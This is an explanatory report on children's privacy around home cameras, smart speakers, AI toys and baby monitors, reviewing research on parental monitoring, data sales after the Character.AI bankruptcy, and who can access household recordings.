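Home cameras record nannies, cleaners and carers, whose employers may also ask them to check what a camera or another device has recorded. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK who dealt with AI cameras or speakers at work and also used smart devices in their own homes. All 18 were concerned about what smart cameras collected about them. One live-in nanny said a previous employer had put cameras in her bedroom. Another worker said a camera that could detect crying had turned to face her while she held a crying baby.

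A few participants said that their employers asked them to monitor what children, mostly aged 6 to 12, said to smart speakers. One who had reviewed a child's questions said it "felt like a privacy intrusion for both me and the child". A child may know that her parents can see her questions but not that the nanny, who is with her every afternoon, reads them too.

Some workers found voice histories that their predecessors had left on an employer's speaker. A visiting child's questions could remain on a family's speaker in the same way.

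Some workers valued cameras as proof that they had done their job well, and one thought footage could settle a dispute if she and a child remembered something differently. The interviews give good evidence of how monitoring felt to these workers, but much weaker evidence about children. He and colleagues relied on what participants reported and did not interview any children or employers. Interviews with 18 people also cannot show how common the practice is.

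### A former partner who keeps the password

After a separation, a father who set up the cameras may still be signed in as the administrator. He could see when the children come home, who visits and whether their mother has a new partner. If he still has custody, he has a real claim to know how his children are, but the record also lets him watch their mother in her own home.

In the closest documented case, a company employee shared information about a Ring customer's videos with the customer's ex-husband in 2018, after Amazon had bought Ring. Changing the password would not have prevented this disclosure, which PhillyVoice reported from the FTC's complaint.

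Research on domestic violence also makes it plausible that a former partner could use a child's recordings. He and colleagues cite a study by Stephenson and colleagues, who found that survivors struggle to detect and stop abuse through smart home devices, partly because it is hard to see how the devices work, ownership is shared and legal support is weak. That evidence concerns adults and does not show how often former partners use children's recordings.

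### The buyer of a failed company

Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company planned to include private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Children had told the company's "therapist" chatbots about self-harm and eating disorders. The sale would also include location-related data and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

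The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million and had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the draft terms, chats would move without further consent from users and existing privacy promises would end when the deal closed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

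In November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected that state law barred the sale of users' personal information. They asked the court to at least leave children's conversations and other sensitive data out of the sale. On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s and their associated data would not. The court still had to approve the sale and had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

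This meets much of what the states wanted for children, but probably not all of it. They had also objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, even if those users are now adults. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) notes that Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. Some of the teenagers who used it before then are now adults, and the company's announcement did not explain how it would treat their old chats. Children who claimed to be adults when they signed up could also be missed.

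If the failed company made a home assistant, excluding children's accounts from the sale would protect children even less, because the buyer would still get everything stored about Ella and Sam in Ella's mother's account.

### Advertisers

Many people believe that phones and speakers listen to private conversations to choose advertisements. Cox Media Group, an American media company, appeared to confirm this in 2023, when it started selling a service called "Active Listening". Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that AI could pick up relevant conversations from smart devices, and that the people overheard had agreed to it.

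According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the three firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, thinks that marketers took a metaphor too far and added claims about voice data without understanding the technology. On August 27, the FTC (2026) announced final orders against the three firms, with payments totalling $930,000. PPC Land (2026) reported that the orders last 20 years and ban the firms from misrepresenting how they use voice data, and that none of the firms admitted wrongdoing.

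The case removes what looked like good evidence that devices eavesdrop for advertising. It doesn't prove that none do, because it concerned three marketing firms and not the companies that make phones and speakers. The FTC also said that a working version of such listening would have been illegal without adequate consent, and that clicking through an app's mandatory terms does not count as opting in.

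Advertisers can also learn a good deal without secret listening. Researchers have found advertising based on what people deliberately ask a smart speaker, so a child's daily questions about dinosaurs could be used to target ads. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported that apps for AI toys collect personal data. The evidence so far concerns the tracking and does not show whether it has harmed any child.

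### Police

Police can ask a parent for a recording, or serve a warrant or another legal demand on the company that stores it. How much they could get from the company depends largely on what it has kept. With Google's default settings, that could include 18 months of voice requests. Meta would have nothing readable to hand over from the encrypted version of Muse it has promised, although police could still go to the owner.

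Investigators' access could help or harm a child. Footage might support a child's account of abuse when no adult believes her. But investigators might also see a teenager's argument with his father, or a wrong guess by the assistant about what he was doing. They would need the original recording to check that guess, and the company may have deleted the recording and kept only the text.

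## What does parental monitoring do to teenagers' autonomy and trust?

Parents will probably use a home assistant's record more than anyone else with access to it. Research on older forms of monitoring suggests that its effect on teenagers depends heavily on whether they see it as prying. Dutch teenagers who felt that their parents invaded their privacy became more secretive, and a year later their parents reported knowing less about them. But routine tracking of school marks, location and spending, which most Dutch teenagers accept, has no clear link with anxiety or depression. Nearly all of this research concerns conversations, phones and apps, and much of it cannot separate cause from effect.

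### How parents come to know things

By the 1990s, many researchers believed that monitoring protects teenagers from delinquency, because teenagers whose parents knew a lot about their lives got into less trouble. The advice to monitor teenagers spread to prevention programmes and television advertisements. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that most of the studies defined monitoring as something parents do, but measured it by asking how much parents knew. A father who questions his son every evening and a father whose son volunteers everything would get the same score if both knew where their sons were on Saturday night.

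In 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr published research on Swedish 14-year-olds that separated what parents do from what they know. They asked about solicitation (seeking information from the child or from other people), control (rules that require the child to say where she is going) and disclosure (what the child tells her parents). Parents' knowledge came mostly from disclosure.

According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines also found that parents knew what their teenagers told them, and that trying to monitor did not always help parents learn more. Some Chilean teenagers told their parents almost everything even though their parents weren't actively monitoring them.

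Teenagers who get on well with their parents may tell them more and also get into less trouble. If so, the parental knowledge measured in older research is partly a sign of a good relationship. A device that gave parents the same knowledge without the teenager telling them anything might not bring the same benefit.

Stattin and Kerr's measure also had a weakness. They described the disclosure as voluntary, but they asked only one question about whether the teenager was willing to tell. Some of what they counted as disclosure may have been answers that teenagers gave only after a parent pressed them.

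### Which way the influence runs

Studies that follow the same teenagers for several years suggest that teenagers influence their parents' monitoring at least as much as the reverse. Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, interviewed 1,087 adolescents from 12 cultural groups in nine countries, at about age 13 and again at about 15. In every group, adolescents' disclosure predicted their parents' questions and rules. For example, a father may ask his daughter about a party because she mentioned it. Secrecy was associated with aggression and other behaviour problems in all the groups. However, only the adolescents reported on family communication, so a teenager's mood could have affected all of her answers.

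Parents may also relax their control when a teenager withdraws. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Dutch study by Keijsers and colleagues (2009) that followed families while the children were between 13 and 16. As the teenagers became more delinquent and disclosed less, their parents eased control. Anyone who surveyed those families only at the end could have concluded that lax parenting causes delinquency.

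Teenagers' secrecy and drinking influence each other. McCann, Perra and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency*, followed 4,937 pupils in Northern Ireland from about age 11 to 16. According to the summary of that study in *How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents?* (Baudat, Mantzouranis and colleagues, 2022), pupils who kept fewer secrets later drank less often, and pupils who drank often later kept more secrets.

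Parents' own monitoring efforts sometimes seem to help. Laird and colleagues (2010) found that American mothers' questions preceded a fall in delinquency among young adolescents who had a lot of unsupervised time, and among those who doubted their parents' right to make rules. But in Swedish research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, rules about reporting one's whereabouts were linked to choosing less delinquent friends among older adolescents and more delinquent friends among younger ones.

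### When monitoring feels like prying

Family researchers use the term privacy invasion for a child's sense that her parents have snooped or intruded. In *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013), Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents and both their parents for three years, starting when the adolescents were about 13. Mothers and fathers of those who felt more invaded reported knowing less about them a year later. For mothers, this was partly because the adolescents had become more secretive in the meantime.

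Hawk warned in Nautilus' *Parents Shouldn't Spy on Their Kids* that highly intrusive behaviour by parents "is ultimately going to backfire on them". The study supports that warning better than most surveys could, because the teenagers felt invaded first and the parents themselves later reported knowing less about them. It doesn't prove that the snooping caused the change, since a relationship that was already going wrong could make a teenager feel invaded one year and tell her parents less the next.

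Ordinary rules can also have mixed effects. In Swedish research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall also describe, Kakihara and colleagues (2010) found that parental rules predicted less rule-breaking outside the home but also lower self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring made adolescents feel overcontrolled, and that feeling predicted more rule-breaking, more symptoms of depression and lower self-esteem.

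An earlier experiment by Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver (2009) tested how teenagers interpret parental control. American adolescents read invented stories that varied in how strict the parents were and what they were strict about. When the parents were very controlling, readers saw them as intrusive and thought the teenager in the story would feel she mattered less. They reacted worst to control over personal matters, which teenagers generally regard as their own business. Because the researchers set the level of control, differences between families can't explain the result. However, the experiment doesn't show how teenagers respond to living with a controlling parent.

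### What Dutch parents track digitally

The fullest recent evidence on digital tracking comes from Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*. In October 2024, they surveyed 525 Dutch pairs of one parent and one adolescent aged 11 to 18. The adolescents' average age was 14, and four in five parents were mothers. Parents reported how often they checked their child's location, the money in the child's bank account, and school information such as marks and attendance.

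| How often parents checked | School | Location | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.6% | 34.3% | 9.9% |
| Several times a year | 15.6% | 20.8% | 33.5% |
| Several times a month | 32.8% | 15.8% | 43.4% |
| Several times a week | 41.7% | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| Several times a day | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

In all, 99.6% of parents tracked at least one of the three, but that includes parents who open the school's website only a few times a year. Fewer parents (65.7%) tracked location, and about 29% checked it at least several times a week. Only 7.8% checked all three equally often.

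Parents checked school information more often for younger adolescents but checked location slightly more often for older ones, presumably because older teenagers go out more. The location finding is a small exception to the usual pattern, in which parents gradually reduce their oversight as children get older.

Boele and colleagues expected adolescents who were tracked more to have more depression, anxiety and autonomy frustration, which is the feeling that one has to do most things instead of choosing them. They found no robust link between tracking and any of the three. For autonomy frustration, the coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. Adolescents whose parents checked their money more often were slightly less anxious (−0.17), but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, sex and education. Adolescents whose parents checked school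 information more often didn't feel more pressure at school.

Parents who described themselves as more overprotective checked their teenagers' school information (0.14), location (0.18) and money (0.13) more often. When adolescents rated their parents' overprotectiveness, the link appeared for school (0.19) and money (0.16) but not for location (0.06). These effects are small. Parents who described themselves as more emotionally supportive also checked school information more often (0.18), so frequent checking alone doesn't show that a parent is controlling.

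In 2024, parents who found uncertainty hard to bear or saw the world as dangerous tracked their teenagers more, but general anxiety did not predict tracking. Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.17, corresponds to only about 3% of the variation in tracking between parents. Boele and colleagues added this analysis after the ones they had planned, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

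Most adolescents accepted the tracking. About a quarter said that tracking their location was not okay, but only 0.8% rejected all three kinds of tracking, and 28.2% found all three entirely okay. In a follow-up six months later with 271 pairs, the adolescents said how often they believed their parents tracked them. About half gave answers that matched their parents'. When the answers differed, the adolescent often thought the parent tracked them more than the parent had reported. In 4% to 7% of pairs, depending on the area, the parent reported tracking that the adolescent didn't believe was happening.

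Boele and colleagues also compared these families with 175 pairs from 2019. Parents in 2024 tracked location more often, and adolescents accepted it more. Greater acceptance could mean that families have learned to handle tracking well, or that teenagers no longer expect anything else.

The study may have missed families in which a teenager strongly resents her parents' checking, because parents and adolescents signed up together. Boele and colleagues also asked only one question about each kind of tracking and none about phone use, which teenagers may regard as more private than their marks.

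American results on location tracking look similar. According to Boele and colleagues, *Digital location tracking* (Burnell, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) found that 51% of 646 parents tracked their adolescent's location, and that how often they did so was not linked to the adolescent's emotional or behavioural problems. *The Monitored Generation*, by VoiceBox, an organisation that publishes young people's work, instead cites the same study as evidence that tracking often goes with aggression and alcohol use. Boele and colleagues' account is safer to rely on because they compared the study's results with their own measures. A single study also could not show that such a link is common.

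### Apps that read a teenager's phone

Apps that let parents see messages and installed apps have a worse record than location tracking. Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues surveyed 215 American pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018). They found that 54% of the parents used such technology at least rarely, and about 19% of the teenagers didn't know whether their parents used it.

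Parents who said they allowed their teenagers less autonomy were more likely to use monitoring technology. The odds fell by about two-thirds with each extra point on a five-point autonomy scale. The odds doubled with each extra point on a scale of teenagers' online victimisation, which covered harassment, sexual solicitation, leaked information and explicit content. They also doubled with each extra point on a scale of teenagers' problems with their peers.

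Ghosh and colleagues suggest that parental monitoring apps may reinforce a style of parenting that harms teenagers, and they found little evidence that the apps protect anyone. The second finding is better supported than the first. They ran the survey only once and asked about victimisation over the previous year, so some teenagers may have been victimised before the app was installed.

Many children who review these apps dislike them. *Safety vs. Surveillance*, by Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, examines 736 reviews written by children aged 8 to 19, which two people identified by reading more than 29,000 reviews on Google's app store. The children gave an average of 1.79 stars, and 76% gave only one. The remaining reviews, presumably from parents, averaged 3.66 stars. Among children who disliked an app, the most common complaint was that it restricted them too much, followed by invasion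 of privacy. Some said their parents should have talked to them instead of installing the app.

These reviews are some evidence of what children object to and what can change their minds, but they can't show how common such feelings are, because a teenager who barely notices an app is unlikely to review it. About a fifth of the reviews gave three stars or more. In some of these, children said the app helped them control bad habits or kept them safe. In others, they liked being able to negotiate with their parents for more freedom.

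### Consent and reciprocity

British teenagers draw a similar distinction between kinds of monitoring. In a University of Oxford study, Hertog, Nash and Weinstein held seven focus groups with 16- and 17-year-olds from varied backgrounds. The participants generally accepted location tracking more than monitoring of what they did online, especially when family members could all see one another's location. They also accepted monitoring more readily if their parents had discussed the technology openly and gave them more independence as they grew up. Their responses ranged from cooperating to finding ways around the controls.

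Pupils at private schools reported the most parental controls, but they were also more likely to say they used the technology to regulate themselves. A limit on evening phone use feels different to a boy who asked for help with it than to one who didn't. Teenagers can explain such a difference in detail in a focus group, but focus groups can't measure how much trust a family gains or loses.

One young person quoted by VoiceBox said that if parents are spying, "you're not gonna want to talk to them about anything serious". Another described a 19-year-old university friend whose parents had installed a tracking app on his phone when he was in high school and insisted that he keep it after he moved out. His mother called whenever he left a set area, and once sent the campus police to check on him when he had spent the night at a friend's place. VoiceBox also reports that young people share their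 locations with friends by choice. Many of them therefore object to one-sided tracking rather than to the technology itself.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Hawk and colleagues found that privacy invasion predicts secrecy, whereas Boele and colleagues found little sign that tracking harms teenagers. The simplest explanation is that they measured different things. Hawk's team asked adolescents whether they felt their privacy was invaded, and Boele's asked parents how often they checked. If a father looks at his daughter's location every day with her agreement, he would score high on Boele's measure, but she could score low on Hawk's.

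The remaining differences may come from how the studies were designed. Many of the surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they measure everything once. The table lists four ways such a survey could mislead, with each arrow meaning "causes".

| What may be happening | Causal diagram | What a survey could wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy comes first | secrecy → monitoring | Monitoring makes teenagers secretive |
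| A fearful parent affects both | parent's fear → tracking; parent's fear → teenager's anxiety | Tracking makes teenagers anxious |
| Teenagers in trouble get more monitoring, which helps a little | trouble → monitoring → less trouble | Monitoring causes trouble, or does nothing |
| Some families monitor secretly and others by agreement | secret monitoring → less trust; agreed monitoring → more trust | Monitoring has no effect on trust |

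Following families over time helps with the first problem, since later secrecy can't cause earlier snooping, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between families. *Adolescent perceptions of parental privacy invasion and adolescent secrecy* (Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues) describes the relationship between invasion and secrecy as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole group disappears or reverses within its parts.

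Suppose that Ella and her friend Nora, from the invented example described earlier, are now 15. Ella's parents pry once in March and twice in April, and she keeps four secrets in March and three in April. Nora's parents pry six times in March and seven times in April, and she keeps nine secrets in March and eight in April. Nora's parents pry more than Ella's and Nora keeps more secrets, but each girl keeps fewer secrets in the month when her own parents pry more. A parent deciding whether to pry needs to know what would happen in her own family, and a comparison between families can mislead her. Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, separated comparisons between families from comparisons within them for the same reason.

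The second diagram fits what Boele and colleagues found about parents who see the world as dangerous. Such a parent might check her child's location more often and also pass her fears on to the child. A survey would then find that tracked teenagers are more anxious, even if tracking had no effect. Boele and colleagues found no link between tracking and anxiety, so parents' fear doesn't seem to have produced a misleading one in their data. Such fear is still a good reason to doubt any survey that does find a link.

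If parents start monitoring because their teenager is already having trouble, comparing monitored teenagers with others could hide a real benefit. Suppose most teenagers have five bad experiences online each year, but parents install an app only for those who would otherwise have ten, and the app reduces those to eight. A survey would find eight bad experiences among monitored teenagers and five among the others, so the app would look harmful even though it had helped. If the app helped more, or the monitored teenagers had less trouble to begin with, the two groups could look the same.

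In the 215 families that Ghosh and colleagues studied, parents who thought their teenagers had more trouble did not monitor them more. Only the teenagers' own reports of trouble predicted monitoring. This counts against one possible explanation of the study's results, that parents installed the apps in response to trouble. It suggests that many of these parents were reacting to something else, or to nothing in particular.

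The fourth diagram matters most for home assistants. If secret monitoring lowers trust by two points in ten families and agreed monitoring raises it by one point in twenty, the average change across all thirty is zero. A study that didn't measure consent would find that monitoring has no effect. Few of the adolescents in Boele's follow-up were unaware of their parents' tracking, so her results provide little evidence about secret tracking.

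An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could recruit families who all want a monitoring app, randomly choose which get it first, and ask about trust and disclosure before and after. Without such evidence, firm claims in either direction are not justified. *Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age* (2024), a chapter in an academic handbook, calls the evidence on the effectiveness of parents' monitoring of media use "limited and inconclusive". Hertog, Weinstein and Zhao write in *Data-Driven Parenting* that researchers have mostly studied short-term safety and know little about how monitored children fare as adults.

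### What young people do about voice assistants

Research on voice assistants is closer to the situation at home, although it deals more with privacy in general than with parents. *Privacy by Voice* (Campbell and Shrestha, 2026) surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who used assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Their average age was between 18 and 19, and about 40% rarely used an assistant.

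The participants' concern about privacy averaged 3.61 on a five-point scale, but they averaged only 3.03 for protecting themselves, for example by deleting their voice history, changing permissions or refusing certain features. Their understanding of the companies' practices and trust in them averaged 2.52. In earlier focus groups with young Canadians, some had gone further and physically disconnected a microphone.

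Confidence was the best predictor of whether participants acted, with a coefficient of 0.37 compared with 0.34 for worry about risks. Worried participants were no more confident than others once the researchers accounted for the other factors. A young person can therefore be quite concerned about a speaker and still leave its settings alone because she doesn't know how to change them. Campbell and Shrestha recommend putting all privacy controls in one place and deleting young people's voice history automatically after 30 days.

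Those measures would help less with a shared speaker. Campbell and Shrestha note that parents control the settings in many households, which can leave young people feeling that they have to go along with the family's habits. Even a 16-year-old who is confident about deleting recordings can't do it if she can't open her father's account. Participants reported their own privacy behaviour at a single point in time, and the survey didn't measure whether parents used the recordings to monitor anyone, so it can't show how monitoring affects young users.

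### Pediatric advice by age

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for pediatricians, tailors its advice on monitoring children's online activities to the child's age. It last updated this advice in December 2025. It says, roughly, that whether monitoring stifles independence depends on the kind of monitoring, and that parents should leave more decisions to children as they grow.

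For children about 8 to 10, the Academy supports closer monitoring, with limits on time and content, devices in shared rooms, and parents who watch and play alongside the child. From about 10 to 13, it suggests regular conversations about what the child does and feels online. Children this age can help set the family's rules and the consequences for breaking them, and the Academy considers some testing of those rules normal.

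For teenagers aged about 14 to 17, the Academy favours active monitoring, in which parents help them understand what they see and do online, over monitoring that mainly restricts them. It advises parents to keep talking with their teenagers, revise the rules to allow more independence, and notice what the teenagers do well. From age 18, it recommends that parents offer support and help with problems as needed.

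One of the studies behind this advice covered 945 adolescents aged 10 to 18. They talked more openly about their online lives when their parents' monitoring left them some freedom, and hid more when their parents used controlling methods. The Academy warns that much of this research used data from a single point in time, so it isn't clear whether monitoring makes teenagers secretive or risky behaviour makes parents monitor.

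Baudat and colleagues found a similar pattern among 332 Swiss adolescents with an average age of 15. The 36% who told their parents the most also described the most involved parents and the most support for their independence. The 27% who relied most on secrets and lies described the least of both, and were more likely to have a drinking problem. This was also a single survey, so it can't show which causes which. The Academy's advice still seems sensible, because talking with a teenager and giving her a say in the rules are unlikely to do much harm even if the research turns out to be wrong.

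### From phones to the living room

Some of these findings probably carry over to an assistant that records speech and behaviour indoors. Hawk's adolescents were describing their parents, so the link between feeling invaded and becoming secretive doesn't depend on a particular technology. A teenager who discovers that her mother has been asking the assistant about her could feel much the same as one whose mother has read her diary. The preference for openness and reciprocity should also carry over, because teenagers' reasons for it concern trust rather than location sharing.

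The reassuring results apply less well to AI assistants. The adolescents in Boele's study accepted checks on their marks, money and location, which reveal little about what a teenager feels or says to a friend. An assistant could record both, and teenagers resist control most strongly over personal matters. A quarter of the adolescents objected even to location tracking, and a transcript of an argument with a boyfriend is surely more private than a location.

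The type of information differs as well. Boele and colleagues describe digital tracking as precise but lacking emotional cues. For example, a school website can show a bad mark without explaining it. An assistant can offer an explanation, but it is a guess. In the invented week, the assistant wrongly inferred that Ella had fallen out with Nora. If Ella were 15 and her mother raised the supposed quarrel at dinner, Ella would learn both that the assistant had been reporting on her and that its report was wrong. Hertog, Weinstein and Zhao warn that parents already tend to overestimate how much they know about their children's risky behaviour. A fluent daily summary could lead them to overestimate it further.

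AI monitoring is also harder to make reciprocal than location sharing. Two people can share their locations with each other in a few taps, but only the adults who manage the home can use the AI features of Google's cameras. Although Ella could ask her mother where she is, she couldn't ask the assistant what her parents had said about her after she went to bed, even if it had recorded the conversation.

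Monitoring may also benefit teenagers. A message from the assistant that Ella is home could spare her a phone call in front of her friends, and a parent who can see that everything is fine may ask fewer irritating questions. Families could agree to limit the assistant to such messages. VoiceBox, which is mostly critical of monitoring, accepts that it can be a necessary safeguard for a young person with a severe medical condition.

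The most important difference may be how a teenager can avoid the monitoring. When she is out, she can leave her phone at a friend's house, turn off location sharing and argue about it later, or not mention where she went. Indoors, she can avoid an assistant that listens all day only by watching what she says or staying out of the rooms it covers, which are likely to be the kitchen and living room, where she would otherwise talk to her parents. If monitoring makes teenagers more secretive indoors as well, her parents could get a fuller record of her movements but hear less from her, when most of what they knew came from what she chose to tell them.

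## What is known about younger children who grow up with a listening device?

Children under about ten need supervision, so the main questions are what they understand about a device that records them and how it affects them, more than whether adults should watch them. Many know that a speaker hears them, but fewer understand that it keeps what they say or that a parent can look it up later. Short experiments show that children as young as five behave better when they believe someone is watching. No long-term evidence shows how growing up with an AI assistant affects a child's development.

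### What children think happens to their words

A child can observe only some of what a voice assistant does. When six-year-old Tom asks for a song and it plays, he learns that the speaker understood him, but he sees and hears no sign that his request was saved to his mother's account.

This may be why children understand storage so poorly. Szczuka, Strathmann and colleagues followed 20 children from 16 families over time (*How do children acquire knowledge about voice assistants?*, 2022). The children knew more about how an assistant processes speech than about how it stores speech or who can access it. Their parents' help improved their understanding of processing but not of storage. Children who knew more about storage were less willing to tell the assistant a secret, so this gap could affect what gets recorded. However, the sample was small, and the children who knew more may have been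 more cautious to begin with.

Researchers at the University of Michigan similarly found that children rely on what they can see. When asked where YouTube keeps what it remembers about them, the children pointed to the part of the screen labelled "history", although the data is on YouTube's servers. Roberts, in *How do kids understand digital privacy?*, also reports that younger children didn't understand that a company can draw conclusions about them by combining pieces of information, as a home assistant does when it builds a profile.

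Children and Screens, an American organisation that studies digital media and child development, advises parents in *New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) to teach children about privacy risks from a young age and make sure they know what a robot can do. This advice is reasonable, but the results from Szczuka's team suggest that explanations at home may not be enough. The team concluded that the assistants should explain themselves. Tom could learn from a speaker that told him, "I've saved that, and your mum can read it."

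### Whether a toy can tell a parent

The same problem is more serious with talking toys, because a child may confide in a toy. For *Toys that Listen* (2017), McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues watched nine children aged 6 to 10 play with two internet-connected toys, Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, and interviewed the children and their parents. Hello Barbie's website let parents listen to recordings of their child and share them on social media.

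Six of the nine children did not think a parent could hear what they told the toy unless the parent was nearby. Only one explicitly said a parent could hear if the toy was recording. One six-year-old boy believed the toy remembered what he said but did not think his parent could hear, and he was willing to tell it a secret. When his parent explained that everything he told the doll would end up on the computer, he answered, "That's pretty scary."

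His answers show that a child can know a toy remembers without realising that someone else can read its memory. Warning him that "the toy remembers what you say" would not have corrected his mistake.

The parents were divided about the recordings. One thought they could help if her daughter was going through something difficult, but would have preferred the girl to tell her directly. Another found the idea of listening in "creepy" and doubted she would have time for it. None of the nine would have shared the recordings on social media. The study shows which misunderstandings are possible, but nine families from the Seattle area can't show how common they are.

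### Who children mind hearing them

A larger study from Scotland shows that children care who is listening. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 and interviewed 28 primary-school children in small groups. Of the children surveyed, 92% had a smart speaker at home.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you be upset if strangers could listen to everything you said to the speaker? | 71% | 12% | 17% |
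| Would you be upset if people in your home could? | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Would you feel comfortable if the speaker recognised your voice? | 61% | 18% | 21% |

In the questionnaire, most children were much less worried about their families than about strangers. But in the interviews, most disliked the idea of relatives listening too, and siblings bothered them most. One child didn't want a brother to hear about song choices because he "always makes fun of me". Another, who used the speaker only for impersonal things, was still annoyed at the thought that parents might have access without saying so. Children in a group can talk one another into a stronger opinion, so the questionnaire is probably more useful for estimating how many object, and the interviews for understanding why.

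Most of the children (82%) said they didn't tell the speaker secrets. The youngest trusted it most. Among the eight-year-olds, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and 13% trusted it more. One girl's reason was that "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not". A boy said he talked to Alexa after a really bad day because he didn't want to talk to a human. If his parents received a summary of that conversation, he would lose the privacy that had made him speak.

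Some children suspected that the speaker could pass things on, but they were often wrong about how. One group imagined a secret travelling from one Alexa to another until somebody else's speaker repeated it. One child thought that people sat at computers, listened and typed the answers. Another child made a more accurate guess, writing in a questionnaire that Alexa listens and tells the company it works for.

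These children attended two schools in fairly well-off areas, and most already knew the technology from home. Children who first encounter a speaker at a friend's house, as Sam did in the invented week, may well understand less.

### The age at which tracking stops seeming fine

Young children are more accepting of location tracking than adults are. Susan Gelman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 10 and adults whether it was acceptable to track a person's belongings with a GPS device. According to the abstract in *Recently in the sister blog* (2019), which describes three experiments with 329 children in total, both children and adults found tracking more acceptable when the belongings were one's own. But young children approved of tracking someone else's belongings, while adults disapproved.

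Roberts considers this study together with a later one about tracking people as well as belongings, and reports that children under six felt positive about tracking, each older group trusted it a little less, and the big shift to disapproval came at around 11 or 12.

A five-year-old who says she doesn't mind the camera may mean it but change her mind by twelve, when the old recordings may still exist. Parents can ask her at five, but should probably ask again as she gets older.

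In the Scottish questionnaire, however, the 11-year-olds were less likely than younger children to be upset if strangers or family could hear what they said to the speaker. They also used it less often. The interviewees who didn't mind relatives listening were those who asked it only for things like the weather or the lights, so the older children may have had less to hide, though the study didn't test this.

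### Do children behave differently when watched?

Psychologists have run many short experiments on how being watched by another person affects children. In a 2012 experiment, Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello found that five-year-olds shared more with another child, and stole less, when a child their age was watching than when they were alone. The same year, Kristin Leimgruber and colleagues found that five-year-olds were more generous when the recipient could see what they were giving.

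An experiment published in 2011 by Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram comes closer to a listening device, because the observer was invisible. Children aged 5 to 6 and 8 to 9 played a difficult game with rules that were tempting to break. Some played in front of an adult, some alone, and some after being told that an invisible person called Princess Alice was in the room. How soon a child cheated depended on whether the child believed in her. Excluding the sceptics, being told about Princess Alice reduced cheating about as much as a real adult's presence did.

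A hidden camera also filmed the children, including those who thought they were alone and cheated. The belief that someone was there restrained the others. By the same logic, a home camera should have little effect on a four-year-old's honesty if she doesn't notice it or doesn't connect it with her parents. A speaker that she thinks of as a person might have some effect. In the Scottish questionnaire, 28% of children thought that their speaker had feelings, and another 37% answered "maybe".

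Human observers also differ from a device in ways that make them an imperfect stand-in. A person in the room can frown, and usually leaves after a few minutes. A home assistant stays for years and mostly does nothing visible, so a child may forget about it, as shoppers forget about a security camera. She may remember it when her father mentions something he could only have learned from it. A one-afternoon experiment can't show whether a child who behaves well under observation also learns to behave well without it.

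These experiments dealt with cheating and sharing, so they provide little evidence about whether a recorded child plays less freely. The closest evidence is children's predictions about their own behavior. Most of the children whom Andries and Robertson interviewed said that if relatives or strangers could hear them, they would use the speaker less or only for practical things. One said he would throw it out of the window. Nobody observed whether they would do these things.

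### Baby monitors

Babies cannot form beliefs about being watched, so a monitor affects them mainly through their parents. Older monitors only carried sound or pictures to another room. AI monitors also log when the baby falls asleep, wakes, moves or cries, and some estimate breathing from video or measure pulse and blood oxygen with a sensor in a sock. This nightly record may begin in the first week of life. Parents accept, on the baby's behalf, the terms that govern what the company may do with the footage.

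Many parents buy these monitors because they fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep. In its 2022 guidance on safe sleep, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against using home heart and breathing monitors to reduce the risk of SIDS, because there is no good evidence that they do. It also warned that a device can make parents complacent about measures that do help, such as putting the baby to sleep on its back on a firm, flat surface.

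The advice concerns SIDS in healthy babies. It doesn't rule out a monitor that a doctor prescribes for a particular condition, or an ordinary camera that lets a parent check on the baby from another room.

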